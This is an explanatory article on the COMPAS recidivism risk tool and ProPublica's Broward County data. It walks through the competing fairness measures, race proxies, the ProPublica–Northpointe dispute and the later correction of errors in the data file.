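# The COMPAS recidivism data in fairness research: proxies for race, conflicting fairness measures, and the dispute over the findings

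## The COMPAS tool, the Broward County data and the measures of fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial software tool that American courts, jails and probation offices use to score how likely a person is to reoffend. Northpointe created it in 1998, and the seller has been called equivant since a merger in 2017. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the COMPAS scores and later arrests of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, the accompanying story, that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Equivant replied in *Response to ProPublica* that this comparison ignored the different rates at which the two groups reoffend.

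Researchers have used the data ever since to study two questions. One is whether a model that never receives race as an input can still depend on it through other variables. The other is whether a risk score can satisfy several reasonable ideas of fairness at once.

### From questionnaire to score

Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), presents the tool as a way to help decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what services to offer them. Agencies choose which parts to use. A pretrial office might run only the scales on missed court dates, while a probation office might score everyone for recidivism and violence and give the full assessment only to people who score medium or high. Judges have also seen the scores at sentencing. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after seeing his high-risk COMPAS score. Loomis argued in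 *State v. Loomis* that the use of a secret formula had denied him due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 that judges may consider the scores if they come with warnings about the tool's limits, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The raw material is a set of 137 questions, which, as ProPublica reported, either the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. The software groups the answers into subscales such as criminal involvement (four items on arrests, convictions and the like) or substance abuse (ten items). It then multiplies each subscale by a weight and adds the results up, together with the person's age now and age at first arrest. For the violence score, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* gives the form of the sum:

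raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Northpointe never published the weights. The general recidivism score, which most research on the data examines, has the same structure but different inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, list its subscales as criminal involvement, substance abuse and vocational/educational problems. They also tried to recover the formula, and doubt that the score depends on age as simply as the company describes. By Northpointe's count, only 25 items go into this score, so most of the 137 questions are used for other scales.

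Age has a large effect on COMPAS risk scores. Northpointe's manual gives the example of a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, who is in the top tenth for history of violence but scores only 3 out of 10 for risk of future violence. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

The last step turns the raw score into a decile score from 1 to 10. Northpointe ranked the raw scores of a comparison population, the norm group, and divided the ranking into ten roughly equal parts. In the general-purpose norm group of 7,381 offenders, raw scores for general recidivism range from −2.84 to 1.87 and the fourth decile ends at −0.40, so a person who scores −0.30 falls in decile 5. Deciles 1 to 4 are labeled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

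A decile score therefore ranks a person against a norm group and does not give the probability of a new offence. A score of 4 means that about 60 percent of the norm group look riskier and 30 percent less risky. The agency chooses the norm group, and the same raw score can fall in a different decile with a different group. Northpointe tells practitioners that the scores identify groups of high-risk people but cannot single out a high-risk individual. It also expects staff to disagree with the score in about one case in ten.

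Northpointe does not list race among the inputs to its recidivism scales, so COMPAS is a race-blind model in the fairness literature's terms.

### COMPAS in Broward County

The Broward sheriff's office began using COMPAS in May 2008 for pretrial release, probation and reentry. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010), a Florida State University study for the sheriff, gives the best description of how the tool worked there. About sixteen staff interviewed people at the main jail before their first court appearance, for about twenty minutes each, and took roughly half the information from official records. They used only eight of the tool's scales. The judge who ran first appearances started receiving the scores in March 2009, but the university's researchers could not determine how much he relied on them.

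Many people arrested in the county never got a score. Staff assessed people at the main jail but not at the three satellite booking sites. They also skipped people who refused the interview, people with severe medical or mental health problems whom deputies had taken elsewhere, people with bonds so low that they would probably pay and leave, and people whom the booking desk released with a notice to appear. If these practices lasted until 2013, the people in ProPublica's data are not a random sample of everyone arrested in the county and probably lean towards more serious cases.

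A judge at a first appearance has to consider whether the defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble until trial, but Northpointe built the general recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. In 2010 Florida State University found no published research that validated COMPAS for predicting missed court dates or arrests before trial.

Broward has probably stopped using COMPAS for pretrial decisions. OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, surveys the county programmes that supervise people on pretrial release. For 2023, the programmes reported nine risk assessment tools, none of them COMPAS. For 2024, OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025) counted ten tools and named nine, again without COMPAS. Broward, whose programme was the largest in the state with 9,400 defendants, answered that survey. The unnamed tool could be COMPAS,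 but more likely the county dropped it at some point after 2016, when Angwin and colleagues described risk scores as part of how Fort Lauderdale set bond. The surveys do not cover probation or reentry.

Outside Florida, the use of COMPAS is easier to document for the 2010s than for 2026. New York, California and Wisconsin have used the tool, and Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012. A product description by equivant (2017) on the department's website distinguishes COMPAS Core, for people in the community or recently removed from it, from COMPAS Reentry, for people who have been incarcerated for more than 18 months. The web page for equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) advertises modules for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons, parole and community corrections.

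### How ProPublica built the data

ProPublica chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the sheriff's office. They discarded scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people with a pretrial assessment. Each person had at least three scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear, and ProPublica analysed the first two.

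The score data did not show who was arrested again, so the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They matched these to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state showed when people were locked up. This matching fails when a clerk mistypes a name or date of birth, and a check of 400 random cases found errors in 3.75 percent.

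ProPublica defined recidivism as a new criminal offence that led to a jail booking and came after the offence that prompted the COMPAS screening. It excluded traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date and some municipal ordinance violations. Recidivism in these data therefore means a recorded arrest or charge, so crimes that the police never learn about are not counted.

Two versions of the data are common in the research and easy to confuse. To calculate error rates, ProPublica removed everyone with less than two years of follow-up, leaving 7,214 people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later found a data-processing error in this two-year file. For its regressions, ProPublica also needed the charge that had led to each screening, so it dropped people for whom it found no arrest or charge within 30 days of the COMPAS date. This filtered sample has 6,172 people,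 of whom 3,175 are black, 2,103 are white and the rest are from smaller groups. It records 2,809 of them as reoffending within two years. Studies that use different versions will get different numbers, even if they analyse the data correctly.

The two-year file has one row per defendant and 53 columns, as the case study *Predicting Crime* shows. Most research needs about a dozen of the columns.

| Column | Contents |
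| --- | --- |
| `age`, `sex`, `race` | Demographic details, with race as the sheriff's office recorded it |
| `juv_fel_count`, `juv_misd_count`, `juv_other_count` | Juvenile felonies, misdemeanours and other offences |
| `priors_count` | Number of prior offences |
| `c_charge_degree` | Felony or misdemeanour, for the charge behind the screening |
| `compas_screening_date` | Date of the COMPAS assessment |
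| `decile_score`, `score_text` | General recidivism score from 1 to 10, and its label |
| `v_decile_score` | Violent recidivism score from 1 to 10 |
| `two_year_recid` | 1 for a new arrest within two years, otherwise 0 |

The race column puts each person in a single category: black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a documentation sheet from Criminal Justice Datasheets, points out that nobody has established whether defendants chose their own category or officers chose it for them. It also warns that the file contains people's names and that ProPublica has not updated the file since 2017.

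The Broward County file has no questionnaire answers. Rudin and colleagues added probation data from the clerk's office and could then rebuild all four items of the criminal involvement subscale, but none of the twelve items they count for vocational and educational problems or the ten for substance abuse. When researchers train a model "on the COMPAS data", they create a different model from COMPAS, usually one that predicts arrests from age, sex, charge and criminal history.

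### The measures of fairness

Most of the measures start from a yes-or-no label. ProPublica gave the higher-risk label to everyone with a decile score of 5 or more, because Northpointe's manual says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. Broward County itself used a different cutoff in 2010, when its lightest tier of pretrial supervision covered scores from 1 to 5 on a combination of the three scales.

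Take 100 invented defendants, 50 in group A and 50 in group B, and follow them for two years.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, higher-risk label | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Group A, low-risk label | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Group B, higher-risk label | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Group B, low-risk label | 8 | 24 | 32 |

The **base rate** is the share of a group that reoffends. In group A it is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, and in group B it is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. Base rates also differ in the real data. ProPublica's counts for the two-year file give 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

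The **false positive rate** is the share of people with the higher-risk label among those who did not reoffend. It is 60 percent in group A (12 of 20 people) and 20 percent in group B (6 of 30). The **false negative rate** is the share of people with the low-risk label among those who did reoffend. It is 20 percent in group A (6 of 30) and 40 percent in group B (8 of 20).

**Positive predictive value**, or PPV, is the share of people with the higher-risk label who went on to reoffend. In group A that is 24 out of 36, and in group B it is 12 out of 18, so the PPV is two-thirds in both.

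Each measure of fairness requires some of these numbers to be equal across groups. **Error-rate balance** requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The invented tool fails badly, since among people who will stay out of trouble, members of group A are three times as likely as members of group B to get the higher-risk label. **Predictive parity** requires equal PPV. The tool meets this requirement, so a judge can draw the same conclusion from the higher-risk label whichever group the defendant belongs to.

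**Calibration** applies the same idea to every score, so that people with the same score should reoffend at the same rate in every group. For COMPAS, that means comparing black and white defendants at each score from 1 to 10. The invented tool, which has only two values, shows that a tool can have predictive parity and still be badly calibrated. Among people it labelled low-risk, 6 of 14 in group A reoffended (43 percent), against 8 of 32 in group B (25 percent).

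The tool can therefore look fair or unfair on the same 100 people, depending on whether they are grouped by the label they received or by whether they reoffended. A defendant who knows he will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. The judge sees only the label and does not know whether he will reoffend, so the judge has reason to care about how often people with that label do.

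### Proxies

A proxy for race is a variable, or a combination of variables, that carries information about race and can stand in for it in a model. In a segregated city, a home address is a proxy because anyone who knows it can guess the person's race better than chance. COMPAS has no question about race, but it has one about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues call such questions direct proxies for socioeconomic status, which is correlated with race in the United States.

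A variable can reveal race even if a risk model does not use that information. Researchers can measure how well the variable reveals race from the data alone, by guessing race from the variable and counting the correct guesses. Whether a model uses this information depends on how the model treats the variable. If the model gives it a weight of zero, the variable has no effect on the model's predictions.

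The harder case is a variable that reveals race and also predicts arrest for reasons of its own. Let x be the number of prior arrests, r race (1 for black, 0 for white) and y the recorded outcome, and suppose that on average

y = bx + cr

with a constant left out. Now fit a race-blind linear model, which gets x but not r. With enough data it will give x the weight b + cd, where d is the slope from predicting r with x. The term d reflects the capacity of prior arrests to reveal race. The term cd is the extra weight that prior arrests pick up because they are standing in for the missing race variable, and that is use in the strict sense. If c is zero, so that race adds nothing to the prediction once the model has prior arrests, the extra weight vanishes and only b is left, even where d is large.

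Average scores can still differ between the groups in that case, because one group has more prior arrests on record. Under a looser definition of "use", that difference would also count as use of race. But neither a gap in average scores nor success at guessing race from the inputs establishes use in the strict sense. It is hard to determine whether COMPAS itself uses race in the strict sense, because its weights are secret and most of the questionnaire is missing from the file.

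## Audits that compared COMPAS scores with later arrests

Auditors can compare COMPAS scores with later arrests without knowing Northpointe's secret weights. Researchers had done this before 2016, but they mostly measured how well the score ranked people within each race. In 2009 Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan and two colleagues reported an accuracy of 67 percent for black men and 69 percent for white men. In a 2010 study, Florida State University researchers described the tool's accuracy in Broward County as "equivalent" across races. Angwin and colleagues pointed out that neither group of researchers had checked whether the tool wrongly labelled one race higher-risk more often than another. ProPublica took that check from a 2006 Salvation Army study of a rival product, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. That product had wrongly classed 42.7 percent of African Americans as high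 risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white people.

### ProPublica's error rates

ProPublica sorted the 7,214 people in the two-year file by the label they received and by whether they reoffended. The data-processing error that Barenstein later found affects the counts below for black and white defendants.

| | Low-risk label | Higher-risk label | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
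| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

All the rates in the dispute come from these eight numbers.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |
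| Share of the low-risk group who reoffended | 532 / 1,522 = 35.0% | 461 / 1,600 = 28.8% |

*Machine Bias* rests mainly on two comparisons. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have the higher-risk label. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have the low-risk label.

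The story opens with a false positive and a false negative. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, and had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting, and later went to prison for stealing from a warehouse. The two cases illustrate the errors clearly but are weak evidence about race, because Borden and Prater also differ by 23 years in age, which has a large effect on COMPAS scores.

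By contrast, the other half of the table shows that black defendants with the higher-risk label reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with that label. The gap is 4 percentage points, which could just about be chance in samples of this size. Among defendants with the low-risk label, black defendants also reoffended more often, by 6 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. Someone who used the label as a forecast would, if anything, underestimate how often black defendants reoffend.

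ProPublica reported that COMPAS "correctly predicted" recidivism 61 percent of the time (63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants). These figures are positive predictive values, not overall accuracy, because they leave out defendants labeled low-risk. Across all defendants, COMPAS assigned the correct label to 65 percent (64 percent of black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants).

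### The regressions

The error rates compare all black defendants with all white defendants, who may differ in age, criminal record and other respects. ProPublica therefore also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several variables shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome was whether a person got the higher-risk label. The variables were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. ProPublica fitted the model to the filtered sample of 6,172 people.

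The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477. Coefficients in this kind of model are differences in the logarithm of the odds, and e^0.477 is 1.61, so a black defendant had 1.61 times the odds of an otherwise identical white defendant. That is still not "45 percent more likely", because odds are not probabilities. A replication in Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)* shows the missing step, which is to pick a baseline person. He is a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest. The log-odds for him are the model's constant, −1.526, which gives

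white man: e^−1.526 / (1 + e^−1.526) = 0.179

black man: e^(−1.526 + 0.477) / (1 + e^(−1.526 + 0.477)) = 0.259

and 0.259 divided by 0.179 is 1.45.

The 45 percent figure therefore describes one type of defendant. If both men have five prior offences and a new arrest, the model puts the chance of a higher-risk label at 62 percent for the white man and 73 percent for the black man, who is thus only 17 percent more likely to get it. Among men over 45 with no record, a black man is about 56 percent more likely to get it. *Machine Bias* applied the 45 percent figure to black defendants in general, which the regression does not support, although the model assumes the same odds ratio of 1.61 for all of them.

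Age had a larger effect than race in the model. By the same conversion, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as those aged 25 to 45 to get the higher-risk label. Women were 19 percent more likely than men to get it, even though high-scoring women reoffended less often than high-scoring men (47.5 against 61.2 percent over two years). Hispanic defendants were about 31 percent less likely than white defendants to get it, a result that drew little attention in 2016. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else. It argued that a tool developed mainly on white people may work less well for other groups, and presented its results as evidence of disparate impact on Hispanics.

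Including later arrests among the regression's inputs is unusual, because they happened after the score was given and can't have influenced it. ProPublica wanted to compare people with the same outcome, as the false positive rate does, but those people can have started with very different risks. For example, a hypothetical tool measures everyone's true chance of reoffending and gives the higher-risk label to everyone with a 60 percent chance. In group A, 80 people out of 100 have a 60 percent chance and 20 have a 20 percent chance. In group B, 20 have a 60 percent chance and 80 have a 20 percent chance. In group A, 48 people will not reoffend, and 32 of them will have the label. In group B, 72 will not reoffend, and 8 of them will have it. Even though the tool measured everyone's risk correctly, membership of group A would appear to raise the chance of the label in a regression that controls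 for the outcome.

Controlling for criminal record, age and charge removes only some of this problem, because COMPAS also uses answers about drugs, work and schooling that ProPublica did not have. The coefficient of 0.477 may reflect race or differences in those answers. Later critics added that ProPublica controlled for age too crudely, by sorting people into three bands.

ProPublica also fitted a Cox model, which compares how quickly groups reoffend and can therefore include people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica followed each of the 10,314 defendants from the day of screening until a new offence or 1 April 2016, excluding time behind bars. People with high scores reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's study. The concordance, which is the chance that the person who reoffends sooner in a pair has the higher score,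 was 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for black defendants.

In this model, ProPublica found that high-scoring white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants, while the ratio for black defendants was 2.99. It concluded that the score "is performing differently among racial subgroups", although the difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Even if the difference is real, it does not show that high scores exaggerate the risk of black defendants. By the model's coefficients, high-scoring black defendants reoffended at 1.09 times the rate of high-scoring white defendants. The high-to-low ratio is smaller for black defendants because low-scoring black defendants reoffended at 1.32 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants.

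The violence score's errors differed by race in the same way. Its false positive rate was 38 percent for black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, while its false negative rate was 38 percent for black defendants and 63 percent for white defendants. Angwin and colleagues called the score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20 percent of the people it labelled higher-risk were later arrested for a violent offence. But only about 11 percent of the whole sample had such an arrest, so people with the label were nearly twice as likely as the average defendant to have one. The regression for this score found black defendants "77 percent more likely" to get the label, which compares a 17 percent chance for a black man with a 10 percent chance for a white man with the same baseline characteristics.

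### Northpointe's reply and ProPublica's answers

Northpointe answered in 2016 with *COMPAS Risk Scales*, a 37-page report by Tim Brennan and his colleagues William Dieterich and Christina Mendoza. In its summary of the report, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica replied in July 2016 with an article for general readers and a *Technical Response to Northpointe*, which lists the company's objections one by one.

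Northpointe mainly argued that ProPublica had neglected the base rates of recidivism, which were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. A score that tracks risk will place a larger share of black defendants above any cut-off, including a larger share of those who do not reoffend. The company called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

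ProPublica said that it had accounted for base rates with the logistic regression, which has the weakness described above, and with the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the share of reoffenders who got the higher-risk label divided by the share of non-reoffenders who got it. It is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. ProPublica inferred from these figures that a white defendant with a higher score "is more likely to recidivate" than a black defendant with a higher score.

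The inference is wrong, and ProPublica's own counts refute it. A likelihood ratio gives the factor by which the label changes the odds of reoffending, so the result also depends on the odds before anyone saw the label:

black defendants: 1,901 / 1,795 × 1.61 = 1.70, or a 63 percent chance

white defendants: 966 / 1,488 × 2.23 = 1.45, or a 59 percent chance

The label is more informative about white defendants, but black defendants who have it reoffend slightly more often.

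Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's choice of error measure. It distinguished "model errors", the false positive and false negative rates, from "target population errors", the share of people given a label for whom it proved wrong. By the second measure, the higher-risk label was wrong for 37 percent of the black defendants who received it (805 of 2,174) and 41 percent of the white defendants who did (349 of 854). ProPublica quotes Northpointe as saying that the model errors were of "no practical use to a practitioner", since a practitioner knows the label but not the outcome.

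ProPublica replied that it had deliberately reported the true and false positive rates, because things look different to a defendant who has been wrongly classed as a future criminal. That answer is coherent, but ProPublica's wording blurred the distinction between the share of non-reoffenders who were labeled higher risk and the share of people labeled higher risk who did not reoffend. The table in *Machine Bias* gives 44.9 percent for black defendants in a row called "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend". This figure is the first share, but many readers will take it for the second. ProPublica made this mistake itself in its July article, which said that 45 percent of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified. The correct figure is 37 percent, which is lower than the figure for white defendants.

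Northpointe also argued that COMPAS had what it called accuracy equity, meaning that the score ranks people about equally well in both races. ProPublica complained that the company had smoothed the curves behind this claim and so hidden differences between the groups, but both organisations' own measures of ranking accuracy are close for the two races. A stronger objection is that ranking accuracy within a race depends only on the order of the scores in that race. If Northpointe had added half a point to the raw score of every black defendant, neither the order nor the accuracy would have changed. Equal ranking accuracy therefore cannot rule out the kind of bias that ProPublica alleged, whereas equal rates of reoffending at the same score would.

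Northpointe argued that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by combining medium and high scores. ProPublica had already run the analysis with only scores of 8 to 10 counted as higher-risk, and the false positive rate fell to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The gap between the two groups shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio of the black rate to the white rate grew from about two to about three.

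The cut-off does undermine another of ProPublica's arguments. In its July article, ProPublica reported that COMPAS put 59 percent of black defendants in the higher-risk group when 51 percent reoffended, but only 35 percent of white defendants when 39 percent reoffended. It concluded that the tool overestimated black defendants' risk and underestimated white defendants' risk. If only high scores count as higher risk, the tool flags about 27 percent of black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants in the filtered sample, far fewer than reoffended in either group. By the same reasoning, it would seem to underestimate the risk of both groups. The two shares need not match, because the label never meant that everyone who has it will reoffend.

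The smaller objections changed little. ProPublica admitted that some time intervals in its survival data overlapped, but found the error in only four of 10,985 cases. It answered the complaint that it had ignored which norm group was used for each score by saying that it had used the labels defendants actually received.

### The criminologists' reanalysis

The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the second rebuttal, in September 2016 in *Federal Probation*, a journal of the US courts. They say they endorse neither COMPAS nor risk scores at sentencing, but they worried that a faulty study would derail efforts to reduce imprisonment. They made five objections to ProPublica's work and then ran their own tests on the 5,278 black and white defendants in the filtered sample.

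Flores and colleagues first object that Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. This is true, but Broward County gave those scores to judges who were deciding whom to release, so ProPublica tested the tool as the county used it. The objection also applies equally to Flores and colleagues' own argument that COMPAS is unbiased, which relies on the same sample.

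They also objected that ProPublica had forced a three-level score into two classes. They recommended testing both possible cut-offs, and when they did, their results agreed with ProPublica's.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, medium and high scores flagged | 22% | 42% |
| False positive rate, only high scores flagged | 5% | 14% |
| False negative rate, medium and high scores flagged | 50% | 28% |
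| False negative rate, only high scores flagged | 80% | 62% |

Flores and colleagues describe this as "a somewhat different pattern of results". The overall level of errors differs, but the disparity between the races appears at both cut-offs, so they confirm the finding they set out to discredit.

The paper is stronger on statistical practice. The criminologists are right that ProPublica should not have counted a p-value of 0.0578 as evidence of a racial difference, since its sample had more than 10,000 people and even trivial differences often reach significance in samples that large. They also thought ProPublica had confused its variables by using recidivism to predict an earlier score. When Northpointe made the same complaint, ProPublica replied that its model "wasn't trying to predict who would recidivate" and that it was only looking for a link between race and high scores. That explains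 the model's design but does not solve the problem of unmeasured differences in risk.

The remaining two objections concern what counts as bias. Flores and colleagues argue that a difference in average scores is not in itself bias, and that bias should be tested against the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations maintain. These standards in effect require calibration, and the simplest way to check it is to compare reoffending rates at each score level.

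| COMPAS level | White defendants who reoffended | Black defendants who reoffended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The rates are close but slightly higher for black defendants each time. Part of the gap at the low level probably comes from grouping scores 1 to 4. White defendants cluster at the lowest scores while black defendants are spread evenly, so a typical black defendant in the low group has a higher score than a typical white one.

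A regression on the full decile score avoids that problem. Flores and colleagues predicted reoffending from age, sex and race, and found that black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of white defendants. (ProPublica's similar figure of 45 percent is unrelated, since it refers to the chance of getting a higher-risk label.) When they added the decile score, the ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. They then allowed the effect of the score to differ by race and found almost no difference, so a one-point increase in the score meant about the same rise in the odds of reoffending for both groups. The results for violent arrests were similar, although the odds ratio for race after adding the score was larger, at 1.24, and also not significant.

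This is good evidence that a COMPAS score of 6, for example, meant about the same chance of a new arrest for black and white defendants in Broward County. It does not show that the score predicted crime equally well for both groups, because, as Flores and colleagues note, their outcome measure covers only arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can mean the same chance of arrest for both groups and still exaggerate how much crime black people commit.

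An earlier version of the paper was already circulating in July 2016, and ProPublica published a copy with comments by Angwin before the journal published the paper. H2O's *Ethics and Governance of AI* (2019), an online course book, lists that copy among its readings.

### Agreement on the numbers, disagreement about bias

By the end of 2016 there was little dispute about the main figures. Black defendants in the data reoffended more often and had higher scores. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely to have the higher-risk label as white defendants who did not. People with that label reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, and the score ranked people about equally well in both. Tables in Northpointe's report showed the difference in false positive rates, and ProPublica had published the predictive values that Northpointe relied on.

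ProPublica maintained that black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. Its critics denied that its regression could show this, and they were right to doubt it, for the reasons given above. That dispute was about facts, but in the dispute over error rates, both sides could accept each other's numbers because they disagreed about what counts as bias. ProPublica considered a tool biased if, among people who were not rearrested, it wrongly rated one group as high risk more often, while Northpointe and the criminologists considered it biased if the same score corresponded to different rearrest rates in different groups.

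ProPublica's Jeff Larson had argued that users of the COMPAS score pick a threshold and treat people above it more severely, so the errors at that threshold are what matter. In August 2016, Abe Gong, posting on GitHub as abegong (2016), asked him whether he meant that the scores were statistically off for black defendants or unfair for some other reason. Larson told him to read the published articles more closely. Gong replied that he had read them all more than once, that the two sides were "talking past each other" and that ProPublica had never defined bias. That October, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, writing in The Washington Post (2016), likewise traced the dispute to an ethical question about what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

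ProPublica's position shifted somewhat after several groups of researchers proved that, when base rates differ, a score cannot in general be equally predictive for both groups and also have equal error rates. In December 2016 Angwin and Larson reported the proofs in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. They now attributed the bias to the test's design, which aimed for equal predictive value and so guaranteed unequal error rates. Northpointe had made a similar point about base rates to defend the test, whereas ProPublica used it as a criticism. Northpointe declined to comment, and Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

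Angwin has since stood by the findings. In The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), she wrote that the investigation had proved COMPAS biased against black defendants, and that the tool "overestimated the likelihood that Black defendants would later be arrested". The first claim is defensible if bias means unequal error rates, but the second is hard to reconcile with ProPublica's data, in which black defendants reoffended at least as often as white defendants with the same label.

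### What the audits can show about cause

None of these audits altered a defendant's details to test whether the score would change. They can show that a disparity exists, how large it is and whom the errors affect, but not how the tool produced it. A tool that gives prior arrests extra weight because they stand in for race could produce much the same table of labels and outcomes as one that does not.

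Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes a tool less accurate. His remark makes it likely that some COMPAS inputs are proxies for race, but we can't infer from it how much of their weight comes from their correlation with race. ProPublica's regression can't isolate that share either, because its estimate of the effect of race includes the effects of questionnaire answers that differ by race and that the reporters did not have. The criminologists' test has the same limitation, since equal rates of reoffending at each score help a court interpret the score but can occur with or without proxies.

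The audits also did not test whether the scores harmed anyone. Defendants with higher scores tended to spend somewhat longer in jail before trial, with a correlation of 0.21 in Berkeley D-Lab's replication. Angwin and colleagues warned against attributing the longer stays to the scores, since people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay bond. Judge John Hurley, who ran most of Broward's release hearings, told Angwin's team he had found the scores helpful when he was new to the job but had not relied on them "in a couple years".

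## Errors in the data file and the gap between arrest and crime

Both sides of the 2016 dispute accepted ProPublica's record of who reoffended as accurate. Three years later Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently of his job, found that the two-year file contains almost a thousand too many reoffenders. A harder problem would remain even if the file had no errors, because it records arrests rather than the crimes judges want to know about.

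### The 998 extra reoffenders

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for a full two years only if the county had screened them by 1 April 2014. Under its rule, the two-year file kept anyone who reoffended within two years or had at least two years of observation outside jail and prison. If the county screened two men on 1 September 2014 and police arrested only one of them afterwards, in March 2015, that man would stay in the file because he reoffended within two years. The other would drop out because he had only 19 months of follow-up.

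Barenstein spotted the problem by counting people by the week of their screening. Among non-reoffenders the counts stop at the start of April 2014, but among reoffenders they run on to the end of December. The file contains 998 people screened after the cut-off, and every one of them reoffended. Removing them changes the two-year reoffending rate from

3,251 / 7,214 = 45.1 percent

to

2,253 / 6,216 = 36.2 percent

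Survival analysis also supports the lower figure. Because this method can include people with short follow-up, Barenstein applied it to all 10,331 defendants with usable records and found that 34 percent had reoffended within two years. The same method gives 46 percent for ProPublica's two-year file and 37 percent for the corrected one. He also tried a cut-off in mid-January 2014, because ProPublica had dropped some non-reoffenders from early 2014 who had been incarcerated, and got 36.3 percent.

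The filtered sample of 6,172 people has the same flaw, with a reoffending rate of 45.5 percent. Researchers still use this sample; for example, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), a paper on prediction methods that may decline to give an answer, uses it as its recidivism data.

The false positive rate cannot change under Barenstein's correction. It is a share of non-reoffenders, and he removed none of them, so 1,282 of 3,963 have the higher-risk label both before and after. PPV has to fall, because 623 of the 998 people he removed had the label. They disappear from the count of correct labels, while all 1,282 incorrect ones remain:

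before: 2,035 / (2,035 + 1,282) = 61 percent

after: 1,412 / (1,412 + 1,282) = 52 percent

The false negative rate could have risen or fallen, but it hardly changed because 62 percent of the removed people had the higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent of the reoffenders who stayed in the data. Barenstein's counts by race show the same pattern.

| | Black, ProPublica | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica | White, corrected |
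| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Share of the low-risk group who reoffended | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

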